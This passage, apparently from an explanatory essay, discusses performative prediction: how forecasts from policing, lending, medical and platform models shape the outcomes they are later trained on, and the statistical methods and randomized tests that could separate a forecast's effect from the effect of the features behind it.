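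Predictive-policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police departments send patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) explains that officers discover incidents only where they patrol, so the software's next training data over-represent the places it chose before. Its evidence is a mathematical model. It also describes Lum and Isaac's simulation of one such product, PredPol, in Oakland, which combined the city's historical crime records with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. Neither study measured how arrests changed in a city that used the software.

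Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but 60% of past records come from the first. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the records, and patrols discover crime in proportion to their number, then 60% of the new records also come from the first district. Any other starting split would persist in the same way. If the first district really had 10% more crime, the ratio between the districts' records would grow by 10% in each round. Starting from an equal split, the first district would have 72% of patrols after ten rounds and 99% after fifty.

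Unlike in the bank's case, the forecasts change which crimes are recorded, even if they don't change how much crime occurs. They would appear accurate in either district when compared with recorded crime, and only an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, could reveal the distortion.

### Markets, votes and everyday behaviour

No field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a published AI forecast moving a market or a vote. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites older research showing that the property company Zillow's price predictions directly affect home sale prices. A registered field experiment on a large logistics platform is testing how the presentation of predicted delivery times changes users' behaviour. It is due to run until December 2026 and has no published results.

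People may also react to the mere presence of a predictor. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran an experiment with 1,305 participants based on Newcomb's paradox. In this puzzle, a person can take the first of two boxes or both. The second box holds a guaranteed reward, and the first holds a larger one only if a predictor foresaw that the person would take only the first. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields more. Naito and Shirado found that believing in an AI's predictive authority can still lead people to give up the guaranteed reward.

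This experiment did not involve a deployed system, but it suggests an effect that sensitivity, the theory's main measure, would miss. If people changed their behaviour by the same amount whenever any AI made predictions about them, sensitivity could be zero even though the influence was large.

### Why ordinary records hide the effect

Outside a few experiments, researchers have only the records that organizations keep, and these usually come from one deployed model at a time. The biased coin shows the difficulty. At the stable point, θ = 0.25, the riskier group defaults with probability 0.75. Any values of μ and ε that satisfy μ + 0.25ε = 0.25 explain this equally well, but they disagree about what a different model would do:

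| Explanation | μ | ε | Default rate under θ = 0.25 | Default rate under θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts have no effect | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| True values | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.767 |
| Forecasts explain everything | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.833 |

More records from the same model would not help estimate ε. Records from earlier rounds might, because the default rate rose from 0.70 to 0.74 when θ rose from 0 to 0.2, which implies ε = 0.2. But a recession that raised defaults by four percentage points between the two rounds would produce the same change. As retraining converges, the forecasts stop changing, so new rounds no longer provide this evidence.

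Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2022) study the expected outcome for a person with features x if the forecast is set to ŷ, written E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]. They prove that if the deployed model always gives the same forecast for the same features, the effect of the forecast cannot be separated from the direct effect of the features without further assumptions, because the records contain only one forecast for each x.

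"Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions" identifies three situations in which the effect of a forecast can be separated from the effect of the features behind it. The simplest is random variation in the forecasts, which gives different forecasts to people with the same features. The second is a deployed model that is more complicated than the relationship it describes. If income affects repayment linearly but the bank's forecasts curve with income, any matching curve in repayment must come from the forecasts. The third is a forecast that falls into categories. If a school labels students "at risk" below a cut-off, and everything else about them varies smoothly, a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is the effect of the label. The last two methods require the effects of the forecast and the features to add up without interacting, which is often doubtful, since different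 students may well react differently to the same discouraging label.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on Census records, simulating the influence of forecasts on outcomes. They trained a second model that took the first model's forecast as an additional input. When the forecasts were a fixed linear function of the features, this second model did worse on data from a new deployment than one that ignored the forecasts, because it attributed the features' own effect on the outcome to the forecasts. When the forecasts included a little random noise, it did as well as a model trained on the new data.

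All three methods need a record of the forecasts, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. Medical records look the same in both cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. These patients show what can happen when treatment continues, but doctors may have treated them because they looked stronger than their records implied.

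### What a randomized test would require

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that an organization could run before training a model. It assigns yes-or-no predictions at random, lets people act on them as usual, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If a proportion a₀ of one group and a₁ of the other have the outcome, the number of people needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × (2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²) / (2(a₀ − a₁)²).

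In the radiotherapy example, where 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 25% without, this gives 75 patients per group. Detecting a drop of one percentage point, from 40% to 39%, would take about 18,000 per group. These are minimums, because with groups of these sizes the test would detect the effect only about half the time. Reaching the usual standard of 80% takes roughly twice as many patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available number of people "regions of indistinguishability". They checked their formulas mainly in simulations, some of which used real datasets with the predictions' influence on outcomes added artificially.

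A video platform can easily test the influence of its predictions by randomizing them. In a hospital, the same test is hard to justify because it would mean withholding treatment on the basis of a random prognosis. Regulation also prevents banks from assigning interest rates at random. The test is therefore often unavailable for the systems whose influence matters most.

Even where the test is possible, its simple version assumes that forecasts affect everyone alike. If a poor forecast made half of a school's students work harder and discouraged the other half equally, the average graduation rate would not change, and the test would detect no effect. Comparing random forecasts also measures the reaction to only one round. To estimate how much retraining would amplify that reaction, as it did in the video example, a platform would have to combine the measurement with a model of the whole feedback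 loop.
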